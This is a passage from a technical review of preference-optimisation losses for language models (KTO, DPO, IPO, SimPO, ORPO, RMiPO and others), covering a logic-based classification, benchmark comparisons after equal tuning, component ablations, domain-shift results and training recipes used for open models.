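Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), from Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues, uses single answers with a label of desirable or undesirable, such as a user's thumbs up or down. Let ℓ be an answer's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), and let z₀ be the policy's average KL divergence from the reference model. The loss is

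λ_D·[1 − σ(β(ℓ − z₀))] for a desirable answer and
λ_U·[1 − σ(β(z₀ − ℓ))] for an undesirable one,

where λ_D and λ_U weight the two kinds of label. A pair can serve as two single answers, but KTO then ignores which answers belonged together. Its curve, 1 − σ(z), is flat at both ends. At z = −5 its slope is −0.007, compared with −0.99 for the logistic loss, so answers that the policy gets badly wrong have little influence, whether the policy or the label is at fault.

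### Classifying the scores by their logic

Tang and colleagues' GPO family keeps the score ρ fixed and varies the curve. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) instead classifies losses by their scores, setting aside the curve, β and length normalisation.

They treat "this answer is valid" as a proposition whose probability of being true is the probability the model gives the answer. If the preferred answer has probability 0.2 and the rejected answer 0.1, and the two propositions are independent, then both are valid with probability 0.02, only the preferred answer with 0.18, only the rejected answer with 0.08, and neither with 0.72. Each loss counts some of these cases in favour of the preferred answer and some in favour of the rejected one. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two total probabilities.

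| Loss | Cases for the preferred answer | Cases for the rejected answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gap, as in SLiC | Preferred answer valid | Rejected answer valid | 0.20/0.10 = 2 |
| ORPO, without its supervised term | Only the preferred answer valid | Only the rejected answer valid | 0.18/0.08 = 2.25 |
| Likelihood plus unlikelihood | Only the preferred answer valid | All other cases | 0.18/0.82 = 0.22 |

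The last loss counts "neither valid" as a failure, so it raises the preferred answer's probability even when the rejected answer is far less likely. The other two losses exclude the "neither valid" case.

The classification also shows that the losses share a starting point, SLiC's policy gap. DPO subtracts the reference gap from it, and SimPO subtracts a constant, as if a reference model gave every pair the same gap. Richardson and colleagues note that no such model exists if the data contain the preferences A over B, B over C and A over C, because the first two gaps add up to the third, which would have to be twice the constant. Subtracting the reference gap from ORPO's score gives a loss that nobody had proposed.

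With a reference model there are four propositions and 16 cases. Each case can count for the preferred answer, the rejected answer, both or neither, so there are at most 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) losses. This approach adds a second dimension to the classifier view, in which only the curve varied. It cannot show which losses train well, and it leaves out length normalisation, which matters in practice.

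### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest tuned comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They divided eight losses into pairwise and pointwise groups. The pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. The pointwise losses (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) contain separate terms for each answer. APO-Zero, for example, minimises σ(βℓ_l) − σ(βℓ_w), which is KTO on paired data with z₀ = 0 and equal weights. ASFT is the likelihood-plus-unlikelihood loss from the table above, with length-normalised probabilities.

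Every model went through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training with one of the losses. To fit ORPO and ASFT into this setup, Gorbatovski and colleagues removed their supervised terms and added a slope β to both. In most cases they tried at least six values of β and three or four learning rates per loss, and the study took about 651 GPU-days. The chat models were fine-tuned Llama models trained on UltraFeedback pairs. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5, trained on pairs of worked solutions and tested on six sets of problems with checkable answers. The table gives the best result for each loss, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2.

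| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 30.8 |
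| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 30.8 |

DPO and IPO differ only in the shape of the loss curve, and their results are within 1.4 points of each other in every column. On Reddit summaries, DPO won 91.2 per cent of comparisons with the reference texts and IPO won 91.4 per cent. Sun and colleagues found a squared loss clearly worse than a logistic one, but their losses used a different target for each pair. Tuning seems to remove most of the difference between DPO and IPO.

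The changes to ORPO mattered more. In a separate experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, the published one-stage ORPO had a win rate of 14.8 per cent. Fine-tuning first and then training on the preference term alone raised this to 24.1, close to DPO's 23.4. Keeping the supervised term after fine-tuning gave only 13.4. Liu and colleagues had found SLiC's supervised term harmless on summaries, where the policy has less to learn. Tuning β added another 3.5 points to ORPO and 8.3 to ASFT. The ORPO in the table therefore differs considerably from the published method.

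### Pairwise and pointwise losses

At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on AlpacaEval 2, by an average of 5.1 points. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and none gives a larger difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. Mistral 7B showed the same separation. At 3 billion parameters the average difference was only 0.5 points, and on summaries every loss except ASFT won between 90 and 93 per cent of comparisons.

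The groups differ in more than one way, so comparing losses that use the same score gives better evidence. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, but ORPO applies the logistic loss to the difference between the two answers' log-odds, and ASFT applies it to each answer's separately. ORPO led ASFT by 7.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 at 8 billion parameters and by 2.0 on mathematics at 14 billion. Gorbatovski and colleagues also built pairwise and pointwise versions of two other scores. With AlphaPO's score, the pairwise version led by 0.2 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.4 at 14 billion. With a score based on a different divergence, it led by 0.3 and 0.9 at those sizes.

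Cal-DPO is a borderline case because it combines losses on ρ with a constraint on absolute probabilities, and only the constraint makes it pointwise. Xiao and colleagues had reported that Cal-DPO beat DPO on every benchmark they used. In this comparison, after both were tuned, Cal-DPO trailed DPO by 3.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.8 points on mathematics.

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose an explanation based on what happens when the scores of both answers rise by the same amount. A pairwise loss does not change, but ASFT's pointwise loss changes at a rate of σ(r_w) + σ(r_l) − 1, where r_w and r_l are the two scores. This rate is zero only when r_w = −r_l. In their account, pointwise losses use model capacity to remove differences in average score between prompts, which leaves less capacity for ranking difficult pairs.

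They tested this on networks with one to eight hidden units, trained on 2,000 synthetic prompts. When both answers to half the prompts received a bonus of 0.9, pointwise losses removed more of the bonus from the learned scores, and at three hidden units they also ranked answers less accurately. The accuracy gap disappeared in networks with more than four units, and without the bonus there was no gap at any size. They infer that the two types differ only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. But they have no independent measure of difficulty, and they classify the chat task as too hard for the 3-billion-parameter model and the summarisation task as too easy only because the losses tied on both.

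The range of learning rates searched may be another reason. At 8 billion parameters, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, 3 × 10⁻⁷, so an even lower rate might have suited them better. DPO and IPO did best at the highest, 10⁻⁶. The number of runs does not explain the result. Choosing the best run by benchmark score favours losses with more runs, and NCA had 36, compared with 18 for DPO and 7 for SimPO.

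### Seven components of DPO variants

Zhao, Winata and colleagues identified seven components of DPO variants and added them to DPO one at a time. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model they trained, wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the training pair. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B judged the results on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the average change in win rate over both judges, with and without length control.

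| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.76 | – |
| Contextual scaling | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Mixed reference model | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Constant margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared instead of logistic loss | −1.21 | – |
| Supervised term | – | −2.26 |

Four components helped when added to DPO alone, but three of the gains are far smaller than the standard errors of the GPT-4 win rates (about 0.8 points with length control and 1.5 without). Only length normalisation, which divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, made a noticeable difference. It also shortened the answers by about a tenth.

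Contextual scaling multiplies the score by a factor that is larger when the reference model is more certain about the next tokens. The mixed reference model combines DPO with SimPO:

score = β·[policy gap − α·(reference gap)] − (1 − α)·m,

with both gaps computed from averages per token. Setting α = 0 gives SimPO, and α = 1 gives length-normalised DPO. An intermediate value worked best, which supports Cho's proposal to tune the coefficient of the reference gap. A constant margin lowered DPO's win rate steadily as it grew, so the margin seems useful in SimPO because it stands in for the missing reference model.

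Rejection sampling helped far less here than in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Their sampler replaced random answers from the fine-tuned model, whereas the baseline here already used the best of five answers, which left less room for improvement. The sampler here also accepted answers by their percentile among the candidates rather than by their reward, and then paired the best accepted answer with the worst. The result is therefore evidence about adding a sampler to a pipeline that already selects good answers, rather than a failed replication.

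RainbowPO combines length normalisation, the mixed reference model and contextual scaling. With GPT-4 as judge, its length-controlled win rate was 51.7 per cent, compared with 41.9 for DPO. About one point of that gain came from a change to the learning-rate warm-up, which is not part of the loss. With Llama 3 70B as judge and no length control, the gain was only 1.7 points, from 58.0 to 59.7, and RainbowPO did slightly better without the mixed reference model.

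### Training in one domain and testing in another

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested whether preference training carries over to new kinds of prompts. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on one kind of prompt and tested them on another, going from Reddit summaries to news summaries, from engineering questions to cooking questions, or from cybercrime prompts to prompts about violence. Besides DPO, KTO and ORPO, they tested two online methods, PPO and GRPO, which use reinforcement learning with a reward model.

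The study's main alternative to training on the source domain was pseudo-labelling. A larger model answered each prompt in the new domain, and its answer was treated as preferred and the dataset's original answer as rejected. The table gives Llama's win rates over reference summaries.

| Method | Reddit data: tested on Reddit | Reddit data: tested on news | Pseudo-labelled news data: tested on Reddit | Pseudo-labelled news data: tested on news |
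|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6 | 36.1 | 95.7 | 83.4 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 95.8 | 78.5 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 95.4 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 96.8 | 82.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 87.2 | 80.2 |

The choice of method changes the win rate on news by up to 24 points when training on Reddit data, but by only 5 points when training on pseudo-labelled news data, where fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries works as well as any preference loss. Switching from the Reddit data to the pseudo-labelled news data raises the win rate by 20 points for DPO and 47 for ORPO. Part of this gain comes from the larger model's better writing, but most comes from training on news. When the same model wrote summaries of Reddit posts instead, DPO's win rate on news reached only 62.9%. A tenth of the pseudo-labelled data worked about as well as all of it.

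DPO and GRPO do equally well on news, but DPO scores much higher on Reddit. Its win rate therefore drops by 32 points between Reddit and news, while GRPO's drops by 4. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from these drops that offline losses overspecialise in the source domain, but the figures are not evidence that DPO sacrifices performance elsewhere.

Pseudo-labelling improved results but reduced variety. About 10 per cent of the resulting news summaries followed a template beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2 per cent of the human-written ones. The judge compared summaries one at a time, so it could not detect this repetition.

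Safety results depended more on the loss. After fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, OLMo gave safe responses to 95.6 per cent of prompts about violence. Further training with DPO on pseudo-labelled pairs lowered this to 63.1 per cent, while KTO and ORPO kept it above 95 per cent. DPO caused no such drop on Llama. One possible cause of OLMo's drop is likelihood displacement, which had reduced refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

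### Whether the gains survive equal tuning

Comparisons of SimPO with DPO show how much a reported gain depends on tuning and on the measure used. Zhao, Winata and colleagues compared the two methods after one epoch, and again after three epochs with further tuning of both. The table gives SimPO's lead over DPO in percentage points.

| Training | GPT-4, length-controlled | GPT-4, raw | Llama 3 70B, length-controlled | Llama 3 70B, raw |
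|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | +10.0 | +3.8 | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Three epochs, tuned further | +4.8 | +0.6 | +0.8 | −1.7 |

Further training and tuning removed at least half of SimPO's lead over DPO on the length-controlled measures. Much of the rest comes from length control, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. SimPO's answers were about a fifth shorter than DPO's, so it writes answers of similar appeal in fewer words, which is an advantage for users who value brevity. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison, SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO at 8 billion parameters was 0.8 points, even though they had tried only one learning rate for SimPO at that size.

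The two studies also used different preference pairs. SimPO's lead was larger in the study where the model wrote its own training answers than in the one that used UltraFeedback's answers from other models. Neither study varied the source of the pairs, so the difference in SimPO's lead could come from the data, the starting model or the tuning.

Advocates of new losses can reply that comparing losses after equal tuning ignores how much compute the tuning takes. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral 7B with DPO at several values of β. The training curves looked alike, but scores on MT-Bench varied sharply, and some fell below that of the fine-tuned model. In the eight-loss comparison, one run took eight GPUs three to six hours, so DPO's 18 runs on one model and dataset used roughly 18 to 36 GPU-days.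 A loss that works well without a search would avoid most of that computation. DPO's best settings also could not be reused across tasks and models. The best β was 0.05 for summaries with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, 0.01 for chat with the same model, and 0.003 for chat with the 8-billion-parameter one.

Their own method, RMiPO, keeps SimPO's score but gives each pair its own margin:

m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)·exp(−max(0, Δ)).

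Here Δ measures how much more the prompt raises the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. The loss gives a small margin to pairs that the policy already separates clearly and a large one to ambiguous pairs. Liao and colleagues report better results than existing methods, with training costs 15 to 20 per cent lower. SA-DPO does nearly the opposite, giving a larger margin to pairs whose answers differ more, and Mohri and Zhong also reported gains over DPO and SimPO. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind a loss is correct.

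Liao and colleagues' reason for adapting the margin and not β is also partly wrong in this case. They argue that β changes only the steepness of the loss and not its optimum. With a margin of 1 and raters who prefer one answer 80 per cent of the time, the best scaled score is 2.15. The best lead per token is therefore 1.08 at β = 2 and 2.15 at β = 1, so β moves the optimum as much as the margin does. RMiPO users must also still choose β, m_min and m_max.

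A more straightforward advantage of losses without a reference model is that they save training time and memory. Liao and colleagues report that SimPO takes about 20 per cent less time to train than DPO. The memory saving is easier for DPO to match, because its reference model is frozen and a developer can compute that model's log-probabilities once, before training. According to Lambert, this halves DPO's peak memory use.

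Even carefully tuned comparisons leave some questions open. SimPO changes three things about DPO's score at once, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of any one change. Adding components one at a time helps, but a component's value depends on what it is combined with. Adding the mixed reference model improved plain DPO by 0.04 points and length-normalised DPO by 1.59. Both large comparisons of chat models also took their prompts from UltraFeedback and chose settings using the benchmarks they report. A ranking of losses from these experiments may not hold for other prompts, much larger models or training on newly generated answers.

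### What developers of open models use

Developers who publish their training recipes have mostly kept DPO or something close to it, and have changed the pairs more than the loss. The Tülu 3 team, which released its models in November 2024, used a length-normalised version of DPO. According to Lambert, a large pool of models, including the one being trained, generated the answers in its pairs, and another model judged them. The team included the model's own answers because preference losses only compare texts, so the comparisons should involve texts the model is likely to write.

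The Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 teams independently adopted a different approach in 2025, pairing a large Qwen 3 model's answer, marked as preferred, with a very small one's, marked as rejected. Lambert links this to delta learning, the theory that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. Such pairs also take little work to make, because nobody has to judge them.

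These recipes are hard to reconcile with *AIR*, which found that performance fell when the source of an answer always predicted its label, as it does in delta-learning pairs. One possible explanation is that the two Qwen models, unlike the sources in *AIR*, come from the same family and write in a similar style, so the model being trained learns mainly from differences in quality.

Although the two teams used similar pairs, Olmo 3's developers chose DPO and SmolLM 3's chose anchored preference optimisation, the family that includes APO-Zero. SmolLM 3 has 3 billion parameters, a size at which Gorbatovski and colleagues found little difference between pairwise and pointwise losses on AlpacaEval 2. The two models also differ in size, pretraining and every other stage of training, so one cannot tell from their benchmark scores which loss was better.
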